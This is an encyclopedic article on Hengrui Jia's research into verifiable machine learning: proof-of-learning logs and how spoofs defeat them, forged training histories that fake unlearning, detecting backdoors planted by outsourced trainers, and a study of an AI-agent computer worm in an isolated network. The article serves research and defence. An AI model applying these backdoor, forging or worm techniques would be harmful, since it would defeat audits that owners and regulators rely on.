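# Hengrui Jia's career and research on trustworthy machine learning

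## Education, collaborators and views on AI risk

Hengrui (Nick) Jia is a computer scientist who works on the security of machine learning. As of June 2026, he was a PhD student in Nicolas Papernot's CleverHans Lab at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. Jia writes on his homepage that he will join the Department of Computer Science at the National University of Singapore in 2027 as a Presidential Young Professor, a title the university gives to early-career faculty.

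Most of Jia's papers address the same problem, which is that someone who receives a finished model, or can only query it, sees almost nothing of how it was made. They can't easily tell whether the trainer did the claimed computation, which data was used, whether data the trainer promised to delete was actually removed, or whose model it originally was. Jia and his co-authors have proposed ways to check these things, and in some cases have later shown where such checks fail, including their own.

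The earliest documented part of his education is at the University of Toronto, which announced on 21 May 2020 that he was one of two incoming master's students in electrical and computer engineering to win a $17,500 Vector Institute Scholarship in Artificial Intelligence (University of Toronto, 2020). Papernot's homepage instead lists him as a PhD student from fall 2020. Papernot also says Jia received a Mary H. Beatty Fellowship and an Ontario Graduate Scholarship.

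Papernot is an associate professor with posts in engineering, computer science and law. He took his doctorate at Pennsylvania State University, spent a year at Google Brain and still works part-time at Google DeepMind. He also co-directs the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. He lists 18 current students and postdocs in his group and more than fifty past ones, many of them visitors or undergraduates who stayed a year or less. An older roster of the CleverHans Lab lists Jia's interests as robustness, unlearning, generative models, reinforcement learning and neural networks as intellectual property. Unlearning and intellectual property became the subjects of much of his published work.

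### Papers and collaborators

Thirteen papers carry Jia's name, counting *Finding Private Bugs* (2024), on debugging privacy-preserving training code, which the CleverHans Lab lists and he leaves off his homepage. He is first author of five:

- *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2021), on marking a model so that its owner can recognise a stolen copy
- *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), on logs that let an outsider recheck a training run
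- *A Zest of LIME* (2022), on measuring how alike two models are
- *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025), on catching hidden behaviour that a hired trainer has planted
- *The Erasure Illusion* (2025), on how far tests of forgetting in language models hold up

Jia shared the lead on two more papers. *SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of machine learning governance whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", states that all five student authors contributed equally and are listed alphabetically. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) lists Jia as one of four equal contributors. He is fourth of eight authors on *Machine Unlearning* (2021), which is about removing training data from a finished model, but the first six are listed alphabetically, so his position doesn't show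 his share of the work.

Jia has worked repeatedly with three people besides Papernot. One is Varun Chandrasekaran, who came to the lab in fall 2019 as a visiting PhD student from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and is now an assistant professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. He and Jia have written six papers together: the ones on unlearning, watermarks and governance, two on proof-of-learning, and *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia's only paper without Papernot as a coauthor.

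Christopher Choquette-Choo was an Engineering Science student in the lab from fall 2019 to summer 2020 and is now a research scientist at OpenAI. He and Jia co-wrote four papers: *Machine Unlearning*, the watermarking paper and both papers on proof-of-learning. The later proof-of-learning paper, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), has eight authors, including all seven who proposed the method two years earlier.

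The lab's older roster lists Anvith Thudi as a mathematics undergraduate. Since fall 2022 he has been a PhD student under Papernot and Chris Maddison, with a Vanier scholarship. Thudi led two papers on which Jia is second author, *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022) and *Gradients Look Alike* (2024), which is about measuring how much privacy is lost in a training run. He and Jia also worked together on both proof-of-learning papers and the governance survey. Jia's remaining paper, *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), tests whether a language model was trained on a given dataset. Its first author, Pratyush Maini, was a research intern in the lab in 2020.

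### How training works

Nearly all of this work depends on some detail of how a model is trained. A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In the simplest setting, the trainer has a dataset of inputs with their correct answers, such as photographs labeled with what they show. A loss function measures how wrong the model's answers are. For classification, the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If that probability is 0.9, the loss on the example is about 0.11; if it is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Training is the search for weights that keep the loss low across the dataset.

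No formula yields such weights directly, so the trainer starts from an arbitrary setting and improves it in small steps. The standard procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the computer draws a random batch of examples, works out how the loss on that batch would change if each weight went up slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Chandrasekaran and colleagues write the step in its usual form:

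wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · ∂L/∂w

Here wₜ stands for the weights after t steps and L for the loss on the current batch. The trainer chooses the step size η in advance. This small calculation repeats many times, and the trainer can save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way.

Each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous one. Anyone who has a checkpoint, the batches that followed it and the training settings can therefore repeat that stretch of training and compare results. This is much harder for an outsider without this information, because the random order of the batches makes the intermediate weights hard to guess. The same dependence makes it difficult to delete data from a model. A record in an early batch slightly changes the weights, and every later step builds on that change, so nobody can later locate the record in a particular part of the model.

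### Risk and responsibility

Jia says his research interest is in what risks may come with the benefits of machine learning, "what/who is responsible for such risks", and how to mitigate them. He gives no long answer to these questions on his own. The fullest answer is in the 2021 governance survey, which presents the joint positions of its six authors.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues define machine learning governance as standardising how the parties to a machine learning system interact, so that the system's use benefits society. They identify six parties. The model owner has a task to solve and decides who may use the resulting model. The model builder trains the model to the owner's requirements, using data from a data collector. End users rely on the output, adversaries try to disrupt some stage of the process, and a trusted arbitrator, also called the regulator, audits claims and settles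 disputes. One organisation may fill several roles. For example, a hospital that hires a contractor to build a diagnostic model from the hospital's own records is both owner and data collector, and its patients are among the end users.

The risks fall under integrity (wrong outputs, through accident or attack), privacy (the leaking of training data) and fairness. The authors criticize their field for studying these one or, at best, two at a time. A model's owner who fixes one problem may worsen another without noticing. For instance, training a model to withstand deliberately misleading inputs can make it leak more about the people in its training data.

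The authors argue that ownership must be established first, because nobody can hold a company to account for what a model does unless someone can prove that the model belongs to it. The next step is attribution, which means tracing a failure to the party responsible. The data collector may be at fault if the training data no longer reflects the world it should describe, while a user may be at fault if they flood the model with queries in order to copy it. Some failures leave no trace, and the authors concede that no method existed for detecting, while it happens, that a user is probing a model for private data, since the queries can look like ordinary use.

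Jia's invited talks fit this priority on ownership. Of the nine he lists from 2021 to 2025, seven were about model ownership or recognising copies, including four in 2024 at Purdue, Northwestern, Wisconsin–Madison and the Mila institute in Quebec. The other two were about unlearning.

Ownership has a weakness as a basis for accountability, though, which the survey does not resolve. The proofs it reviews, such as watermarks and training logs, depend on secrets that the owner holds. An owner who would gladly reveal those secrets to recover a stolen model has good reason to withhold them if the model has done harm. This matters less when a company sells a model under its own name, because nobody disputes who owns it, but then a technical proof is hardly needed to establish the company's responsibility.

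Their treatment of auditing is more convincing. The authors distinguish an internal audit, with access to code, logs and weights, from an external one, in which the auditor can only query the model. They say earlier writers tended to treat every audit as external and so concluded that auditing was close to hopeless. For example, a reviewer with access to the code can check that the owner retrained the model without a certain record, but an outsider who only sees answers has no reliable way to tell. The authors therefore advise always keeping a model's logs with it, and they want evidence gathered during training instead of claims made afterwards about the finished product. They admit that such logging is hard because storage is finite, the logs may themselves expose private data, and it is often unclear beforehand what an auditor will need. They also want owners to be able to patch or retire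 a model after release.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues use game theory to show how these interests might balance. In a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and the others respond to what they see. In their example, a regulator moves first and makes two demands. The model must satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the result, with the limit ε below 10 (smaller is stricter). The rate of favourable decisions may also differ between groups by at most 10%. The model's owner sets its own targets and commissions two builders, who compete to produce the most accurate model that meets them without seeing each other's choices. The owner takes one of the two models. The regulator then measures what that model achieves, sets fines or tax breaks in proportion, and can adjust the rules before the next round.

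The example shows that a privacy rule changes the behaviour of contractors whom the regulator never meets, but it is only a sketch. Jia and his co-authors leave most of the payoffs blank, offer no solved case, and acknowledge that exact solutions may be computationally infeasible with many players or repeated rounds. They also assume that the regulator is trustworthy. They name the obvious exception, authoritarian governments that use machine learning themselves, and note that even an honest regulator may have no legal access to the sensitive data it would need. Legal and technical concepts also differ in places, since privacy researchers work on differential privacy while legislation refers to anonymisation. Jia still listed the survey as a preprint in 2026, and it is best read as a research programme. It cites his earlier co-written papers on watermarks, training logs and deletion, and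 fits them into a common scheme.

### The computer worm study

The lab's paper that drew the most press attention in 2026 examines risk from the attacker's side. A computer worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. Guan and colleagues built one that uses a freely available language model and ran it only inside an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, where they had planted common security weaknesses. Jia is fourth of the six authors. Over 15 runs of seven days each, the worm spread to 61.8% of the network on average. The team withheld operational details and informed the Government of Canada before releasing the preprint, which was then under peer review. David Lie, a Toronto professor who had no direct part in the study but had co-written *Machine Unlearning* with Jia, told Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, that it was a "wake-up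 call", and added that AI can also help defenders repair weaknesses. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, reported that not all experts see cause for panic. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the experiment as better evidence that such malware can adapt than that it can stay hidden. It also notes that the test network was vulnerable by design and that ordinary defences such as patching and isolating machines still work. The 61.8% figure therefore doesn't show how far such a worm would spread in a well-kept network.

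## Proof-of-learning and the checking of training runs

Jia and his co-authors had already designed one form of the training-time evidence they call for in their governance survey. In proof-of-learning (PoL), whoever trains a model keeps a log detailed enough for someone else to repeat parts of the run. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes two uses for this log. An owner could show a court that they, not a rival with a stolen copy, had trained a model. A company that spreads its training over computers it doesn't control could check that each one did its share correctly.

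The prover claims to have done the training, and the verifier checks that claim. A spoof is a false proof that passes the check and takes less work to produce than honest training. The scheme is secure only if spoofs are hard to find.

### The 2021 protocol

While training, the prover saves a checkpoint every k steps. For every step, it also records which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples (a short code that changes if the data changes) and settings such as the step size. The training stays the same, and most trainers save checkpoints anyway. The hashes commit the prover to particular data, so nobody can publish a log first and look for data to fit it later.

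When training ends, the prover encrypts the log with the verifier's public key, so that only the verifier can read it, and signs the result with their own private key. The prover then publishes the log or its signature with a timestamp, for example in a public ledger, so a thief who copies the encrypted log can't claim to have published it first.

The verifier checks the signature, decrypts the log and looks at the starting weights. Trainers normally draw these at random from a known distribution. The verifier checks each layer of the network with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures whether a sample plausibly comes from a given distribution, and rejects the proof if any layer fails. This stops a thief from passing off stolen weights as a random starting point. In one experiment, the test detected training after an average of seven steps, when the model was still barely better than guessing.

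Many honest trainers start from an existing model instead, so they must also supply proofs for that model and any model it came from. The chain's chance of passing is the product of each proof's chance, so if each honest proof passed 95% of the time, a chain of ten would pass only about 60% of the time.

Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and picks the Q largest moves in every epoch (one pass through the training data). For each of these, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint wₜ, repeats the k logged steps and compares the result w′ₜ₊ₖ with the next checkpoint in the log. The stretch passes if

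d(w′ₜ₊ₖ, wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where d is a distance between two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance. A single failure sinks the whole proof.

Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest updates because updates in real training tend to be small, while a false log is likely to contain an abrupt jump. When they tested a log with one break, checking only the largest update in each epoch found it. The same number of random checks would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

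### Why the verifier needs a tolerance

Two machines that start from the same weights and process the same batches in the same order still end up with different models. Graphics processors and low-level software add small random differences at each step, and these accumulate. Jia and colleagues add this noise, zₜ, to the usual training step:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · ∂L/∂w + zₜ

"Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice" shows that uncertainty about the path of training (its entropy) grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially.

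To measure the effect, they trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. They divided the reproduction error, the distance between the logged and repeated weights, by the distance between two models trained independently from scratch. A value of 1 means the repeated model is as far from the original as an independently trained one would be.

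Repeating the full run gave an error of 0.955 in ℓ2 (straight-line) distance, while repeating single steps gave 0.001. Software settings that force deterministic operations reduced the full-run error only to 0.569, slowed training, and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They produced no such reduction with the larger ResNet-50.

The verifier repeats only short stretches of training, each from a logged checkpoint, so that errors can't build up. The tolerance δ has to exceed the largest error that arises when an honest prover's stretch is repeated, or honest provers will fail verification. It also has to stay well below the distance between unrelated models.

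### What a check costs

The ResNet-20 run, for example, has E = 200 epochs of S = 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in all. If the prover saves a checkpoint every k = 12 steps and the verifier makes Q = 1 check per epoch, the verifier repeats 200 × 12 = 2,400 steps, about 3% of the run.

The prover has to hand over the data for those steps. In any one epoch, an image has a chance of Qk/S = 12/390, or about 3%, of falling in the repeated stretch. The chance that this happens at least once in 200 epochs is

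1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E = 1 − (1 − 12/390)^200 ≈ 0.998

Each epoch runs through the whole dataset in a new order, so checking 3% of the work reveals about 99.8% of the data, or all but roughly 100 of the 50,000 images. With only one pass through the data, it would reveal 3%. For private data, Jia and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods that let the verifier compute on data without seeing it, though these require more computation.

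Storage is the prover's main burden. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, so at 4 bytes each a checkpoint takes about 1 MB and the 6,500 checkpoints take about 7 GB. For a model with 2 billion weights, 6,500 checkpoints would take 52 TB. Saving the weights at half precision halves these figures. The prover can also save less often, but longer stretches between checkpoints accumulate more noise and need a looser tolerance. One checkpoint per epoch still kept the reproduction error well below 1.

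### The security argument and how it failed

Jia and colleagues could not prove that spoofs are impossible. They argued that a forger who has only the final weights can either work backwards from them or steer a new training run towards them. Working backwards means finding, for each set of weights, the earlier weights that led to it. Each step needs at least one gradient calculation, which accounts for most of the computation in a training step, so they conjectured that the whole path would take at least as much computation as training. In their experiments, the backward paths also led to starting weights that failed the randomness test. Steering a new run would require a training rule that includes the stolen weights, which would reveal the forgery. They relied on experiments for much of the rest of their argument.

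This argument is mostly about how much computation it takes to produce a valid log, in which every step is real training. But the verifier accepts any log that stays within δ at the steps it checks, and such a log could take far less computation to produce.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, soon reported that they could produce passing proofs with significantly less work than honest ones require. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, accepted this conclusion but found the demonstration weak. One of the methods had worked for neither team. Another depended on the attacker choosing the checkpoint interval, k, which the verifier should set. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Zhang and colleagues had used k = 100 and a tolerance of 0.1. When Fang and colleagues made both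 ten times smaller, the method stopped working.

Fang and colleagues also built spoofs that worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computation earlier ones needed. One kind passed even when the verifier repeated every stretch of training in the log. Without these spoofs, PoL would have looked repairable, since a verifier could demand more frequent checkpoints.

Fang and colleagues traced the failure partly to the 2021 protocol's use of one fixed tolerance for the whole run, although honest noise varies from step to step. A tolerance wide enough for the noisiest step allows forgery at other steps. They proved that, for any desired rate of accepting honest steps, each step has a smallest sufficient tolerance. Nobody knows how to calculate it, because the noise depends on the hardware and software in use. A tolerance that adapts to each update stopped every attack known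 at the time, but it isn't guaranteed to stop new ones.

The protocol also relies on the largest weight updates being representative of the rest. A forger can influence which updates are largest, and therefore which ones the verifier checks. A safe sample must include at least one bad update whenever the log contains any. Choosing such a sample without checking every update is an open problem in the study of how neural networks train.

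Even with a perfect tolerance and a perfect sample, someone who knows the final weights might find a genuine training path to them with less computation than the original trainer used. The loss of a neural network has many low points, and many paths can lead to each. A security proof for PoL would have to show that knowing a low point never lets someone find a path to it with little computation, and current learning theory isn't enough to prove this.

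The experiments on this point are more encouraging. Independent ResNet-20 runs ended about 71 units apart in ℓ2 distance, although the weights were only about 55 units from zero, so honest retraining is very unlikely to reach someone else's weights. Fang and colleagues also tried several ways to steer genuine training towards known weights, and none worked.

Despite the attacks, an owner who publishes a signed, timestamped log before releasing a model can still show that they had those weights first. That may settle an ownership dispute, but it doesn't prove that anyone did the claimed computation. A PoL also can't link a model to copies that others make by querying it, which watermarks are designed to do.

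### Repeating the work on several servers

Jia's later work on outsourced training replaces the preset tolerance with a comparison between several parties who do the same computation. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) considers a client who sends data and instructions to a cloud provider and gets a model back. A dishonest provider could plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For instance, a traffic-sign classifier might work normally except when a small white square appears in the corner of the picture. Searching the finished model for such triggers is unreliable. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, missed half of the backdoored models after the simulated provider made one simple change to the training.

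In the new method, RTTD (Replicate Training To Detect), one main server does the entire run in stretches of k steps and returns the weights after each. For some stretches, chosen without the main server's knowledge, the client also sends the same starting weights and instructions to other providers. The client then compares every pair of returned models using Zest, a method from Jia's earlier work that measures how differently two models behave on the same partly masked inputs.

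Honest models differ only through training noise, so the distances between them should be small and similar. With 16 servers there are 120 pairs, and if eight servers are honest, 28 of those pairs are between honest models. The client looks for the 28 distances with the smallest spread and uses them as an estimate of normal training noise, which PoL lacked. It then uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to decide whether the main server's distances to other servers follow the same distribution.

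Jia and colleagues assume that the client knows a lower bound on the share of honest servers, that the servers don't collude and that malicious ones plant different backdoors. Their standard test needs about six honest servers to exceed 95% accuracy, and six were enough even when there were 22 servers in total. With five servers in total, they had to switch to a different test, whose threshold they admit is arbitrary. If malicious servers collude and are at least as numerous as the honest ones, the client may often accuse the honest servers.

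Under the stated assumptions, the method judged 239 of 240 servers correctly (99.6%) over 15 runs, each with eight honest and eight malicious servers. It caught all 120 malicious servers and wrongly flagged one honest one. Most of the tests used image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, traffic signs or ImageNet. In a smaller test with BERT, a language model adapted to sort news articles, the method judged all five servers correctly. Attackers who knew how Zest works could not make their models look honest. However, Zest applies only to classifiers, and the authors knew of no equivalent for models that generate text or images.

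The CIFAR-10 run consists of 45 stretches of 2,000 steps. Repeating one stretch on 15 more servers adds 30,000 steps, a third of the original run. If a provider cheats in a single step, the repeated stretch has only a 1 in 45 chance of including it. Covering every stretch would take the equivalent of 16 full runs. Jia and colleagues consider the single-step case too pessimistic, because models tend to forget a backdoor unless later training reinforces it. Each additional provider also receives the client's data, which may matter more than the fee to a hospital or a bank.

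### Training logs in AI governance

Interest in training logs has since spread from commercial disputes to relations between states. If governments agree to limit or test powerful AI systems, each will want evidence that the others report their training runs truthfully. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists PoL as a possible tool and identifies its scalability and robustness to adversaries as unsolved problems.

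*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, includes PoL in one of six layers of verification. A developer would declare its training runs, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen stretches on a computer cluster that both sides trust. Power meters and other sensors would show whether the declared runs account for all the computing in a data centre. The inspectors could also demand verifiably random starting weights and data order, and test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it was last trained on, as genuine checkpoints tend to do.

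These conditions leave a forger much less freedom than the 2021 protocol did. But Baker and colleagues note that only limited experiments support them and that novel attacks remain possible. A random data order is also incompatible with training in which the model generates new data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning. The sensors limit how much computing a forger can use, but that limit alone does little against the spoofs by Fang and colleagues that need almost no computing.

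Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale and puts PoL and related proposals second from the bottom, among plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. One of these proposals, by Shavit, would have AI chips save snapshots of the weights and record their hashes for inspectors to sample. Jia and his co-authors released working code for PoL in 2021, so the low rating makes sense only for a version that could withstand a hostile state. Ansari finds other mechanisms that treaties would need most, such as meters built into chips, equally immature.

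### Cryptographic proofs and cheaper logs

A zero-knowledge proof offers a stronger guarantee. It lets a trainer prove mathematically, without revealing the data or the weights, that they carried out a declared calculation. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) consider such methods usually too slow to be practical, and cite a 2025 system that needs up to a second per training step for a model with 10 million weights.

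They also criticise schemes that save checkpoints and replay them, because these burden both the trainer and the verifier. In their system, a program beside the training code records a small fingerprint of the weights at every update. The program combines the weights along a fixed set of random directions, hashes the result and adds it to a chain in which each record depends on the one before. It also replays some steps at random during the run, so the trainer doesn't have to store thousands of checkpoints. A trainer who inserts a false update must either change many weights, which makes a random replay more likely to expose it, or leave a mark in the fingerprint. On a language model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

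The weak point is the program that signs the records, which runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy, forge or alter it. Their security proof relies on a strong cryptographic link to this program, but the practical version uses disguised code instead, for speed. That may be enough for their first application, a public leaderboard of research results. A government with full control of the machines would have far more time and reason to break the disguise.

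| Scheme | What a passed check supports | What it relies on | Largest model or task tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | The repeated stretches resemble real training, unless the prover is a capable forger | A suitable tolerance and sample | ResNet-50 on 50,000 small images |
| Replicated training | The main server planted no backdoor in the repeated stretches | About six honest servers and no collusion | An image classifier on ImageNet |
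| Zero-knowledge proof | The declared calculation took place | Cryptographic assumptions | 10 million weights, in the system that Liu and Sharma cite |
| Training Witnesses | The declared data and training rule produced the model, with a limited chance of undetected cheating | A signing program that the trainer can't forge | 2 billion weights |

All of these tests are far smaller than the training runs that Baker and colleagues want states to be able to verify, which use thousands of AI chips for months.

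## Machine unlearning and how to verify it

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. A company can easily delete a customer's record from a database, but it can't find and delete the record in a trained model's weights. The surest form of machine unlearning is to retrain the model from scratch without the record, which takes too much computation to repeat for every request.

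*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) sets a strict standard for methods that need less computation than retraining from scratch. Training on a record and then unlearning it must produce the same distribution of models as never having used the record. The standard compares distributions rather than single models because training is random. Differential privacy doesn't meet this standard because it only limits each record's influence, and setting that limit to zero would stop the model from learning anything.

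### The SISA method

Their method is called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The provider splits the data at random into separate shards and trains one model on each. The models share no gradients or weights, so a record can affect only the model for its own shard. To answer a query, the provider combines the models' answers, usually by majority vote. When someone asks for a record to be deleted, the provider retrains only the model whose shard held it.

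Suppose a provider has 50,000 records in five equal shards. One deletion means retraining on 9,999 records, about a fifth of the data. Five random deletions save less. Each has a 4/5 chance of missing a given shard, so all five miss it with a chance of (4/5)⁵, or about 33%. The expected number of shards affected is

5 × [1 − (4/5)⁵] ≈ 3.36

or about 67% of the data. If the provider handles the five requests together, it retrains on about 33,600 records. If it handles them one at a time, the total is about 50,000, as much as one full retraining but only a fifth of five full retrainings. Waiting to collect requests saves computation but keeps people's data in the model for longer.

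Slicing reduces the work within a shard. The provider trains on the first slice of the shard, saves a checkpoint, continues with the first two slices together, saves again, and so on. To delete a record in the seventh slice, it goes back to the checkpoint from before that slice and repeats the rest. With R slices, one deletion costs on average at most

2/3 + 1/(3R)

of retraining the whole shard. Ten slices bring this to 70%, or 14% of a full retraining in the five-shard example. More slices can't push the average below two-thirds, because the last stages use the most data and almost always need repeating. The provider also has to store the extra checkpoints.

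### Speed and accuracy

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each, and deleted about 0.003% of each dataset.

| Dataset | Records | Deletions | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 250,000 | 8 | 4.63× | Under 2 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 604,833 | 18 | 2.45× | Under 2 |
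| Mini-ImageNet (photographs in 100 classes) | 128,545 | 4 | 8.01× | 16.7 |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 1,281,167 | 39 | 1.36× | 19.45 (correct class among the top five guesses) |

Bourtoule and colleagues calculated the speed-ups from the number of records the model must be retrained on, after checking on simpler tasks that training time grows in proportion to that number. The speed-up therefore depends on how many deletion requests arrive, regardless of the task. With 20 shards, most of it is gone by 60 deletions. They considered this acceptable because Google's data on right-to-be-forgotten requests suggested a rate of about one per million records. However, those requests concern search results, and the rate could be quite different for a model trained on medical records or private messages.

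The loss of accuracy depends on the task. ImageNet has about 1,300 pictures per class, so splitting it into 20 shards leaves only about 64 per class in each. Averaging the models' confidence scores instead of counting votes recovered about four points of accuracy there. Starting from a model already trained on public data helped more. When the team adapted an ImageNet model to CIFAR-100 with ten shards, top-five accuracy fell by less than one point and top-one accuracy by about four. This approach assumes nobody asks for the public data to be deleted.

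A provider that can predict who will ask for deletion can also group those people's records in a few small shards. In a simulation with three countries and different request rates, this reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. Jia and coauthors warn that such grouping may harm fairness, since the people a model treats badly may be the most likely to withdraw their data.

SISA's guarantee also assumes that deletion requests don't depend on the models already released. This assumption fails when people decide to have their data deleted after seeing a model's output. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) restores a guarantee for such cases with a variant that draws the shards independently of one another. Removing a whole class of data is also difficult, because random sharding spreads the class over every shard. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep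 Neural Network Architectures* (2026) develops versions of SISA for this purpose.

### Why the weights can't prove deletion

SISA removes a record exactly if the provider follows the procedure, and Bourtoule and colleagues assume the provider does. Approximate unlearning avoids retraining by editing the weights to resemble those that retraining would have produced. One such method, amnesiac unlearning, stores the changes a record directly made to the weights and later subtracts them, but the record's indirect effect on other training steps remains.

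Researchers have often judged approximate unlearning methods by how close the edited weights come to those of a model retrained without the record to be deleted. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that a close match can't prove deletion, because training may reach the same weights with or without that record.

Each SGD step follows the average gradient over a batch, and two batches with different records can have nearly the same average. An owner who wants to avoid retraining can therefore go through the training log and replace each batch that contains the unwanted record with one that would have moved the weights almost identically. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The new log omits the record but leads to the same final weights, so if unlearning is judged by the weights alone, the model has unlearned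 the record even though the owner never changed the model.

Large batches make forging easier. If the updates from single records have total variance σ², the average over b records has variance σ²/b. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, then gives the chance P that two random batches produce updates within 2ε of each other:

P ≥ (1 − σ²/(bε²))²

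For example, with σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, P is at least 81% for batches of 1,000 and 98% for batches of 10,000. From this, the authors prove that forgeable datasets exist for any tolerance above zero if the owner can choose the batch size and collect unlimited data. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't show what such datasets look like.

They also tried forging on LeNet-5, a small classifier trained on MNIST's 60,000 images of handwritten digits. For each step that used the unwanted image, they drew random batches from the remaining data and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the weights after the forged step differed from the logged weights by about 10⁻⁶. Even when they drew replacements from only 1,000 images, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴.

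Jia and his co-authors had designed proof-of-learning logs to guard against a thief who has only the final weights, so a log that omits the record, though an obvious remedy, may not prove unlearning. The owner who might forge it has the entire original log and needs to alter only the steps that used the record.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure, and that someone outside the company must be able to audit it. Their case for auditing is strong, but their claim about definitions goes further than their argument supports, since an owner who honestly retrains without a record removes its influence even if nobody can verify it. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that definitions based on retraining are generally not auditable, but proposes a definition that auditors can test statistically on the model's outputs.

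### Forged training histories in practice

Forging works only if its errors are small enough to pass for the ordinary noise between machines, which Thudi and colleagues didn't measure. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* for four small models trained on tables, images and text. For LeNet on MNIST with batches of 1,000, unforged repetitions of a training step differed by about 10⁻⁸ on the same graphics card and 10⁻⁷ on a different one, so a forging error of 10⁻⁶ would stand out.

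They then ran the published attacks, including the one in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), which uses forged logs to deny that a record was in the training data. When the attacker had to replace every record in a batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest noise at ordinary numerical precision, and still about 100 times larger at a coarser precision.

Replacing one record in a large batch is easier, and closer to a typical deletion request. The errors ranged from roughly the level of honest noise to nearly 100,000 times that level. They were smallest when the model had a low loss on the record, because the record had little effect on the weights. But the record appears in every epoch, including early ones when its loss is high, and the forger needs a good substitute each time.

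The verifier has to know how much noise to expect. In one test, noise between two types of graphics card reached 10⁻⁶, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ based on a single card would have rejected an honest owner. Suliman and colleagues report that Baluta and co-authors would allow no error at all, a standard that existing attacks can't meet. This standard is practical only when the verifier has the original hardware and software.

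A forger could also invent records instead of reusing real ones. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculate how rare suitable records are. Under certain smoothness conditions, the volume of possible records that match a given update to within ε shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values in a record and r is, roughly, the number of directions in which changing the record hardly changes the update. If d − r is 10, making the tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks this bound by a factor of ten billion.

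A forger would search for such records deliberately, so their rarity alone doesn't rule out success. However, Dixit and colleagues expect that records found this way would differ from real data in ways that statistical tests could detect. According to Suliman and colleagues, exact forgery for a simple network requires solving a set of linear equations, but the solution must also be a valid record, such as an image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 255. They suspect that finding such a solution is computationally infeasible.

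On this evidence, a verifier with the full log and a good estimate of the noise can catch the known forging attacks. The owner might still use one of the proof-of-learning spoofs that Fang and colleagues found to build a false log on a dataset without the record. Someone who sees only the finished model has no log to check, so Thudi and colleagues' main point still holds.

### Cryptographic proofs of deletion

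In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, including Papernot and Chandrasekaran, respond to the call for audits with a cryptographic protocol. The provider first proves that it trained the model on a particular dataset. After receiving a deletion request, the provider proves that it ran an agreed unlearning procedure and that the record is absent from the new dataset. It must give similar proofs for every later update, so that it can't quietly put the record back.

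The team implemented the protocol for linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks, using full retraining and two approximate unlearning methods. Proving the unlearning step added little to the computation needed to prove the training. These models are all far smaller than a commercial language model.

A valid proof shows that the provider followed the agreed unlearning procedure, but the deletion is only as complete as that procedure. If the parties agree on amnesiac unlearning, some of the data's influence on the model remains even when the cryptography is sound. The provider could also add the same data again under a fake user's name. Eisenhofer and colleagues do not address this problem, because an honest user might happen to submit identical data.

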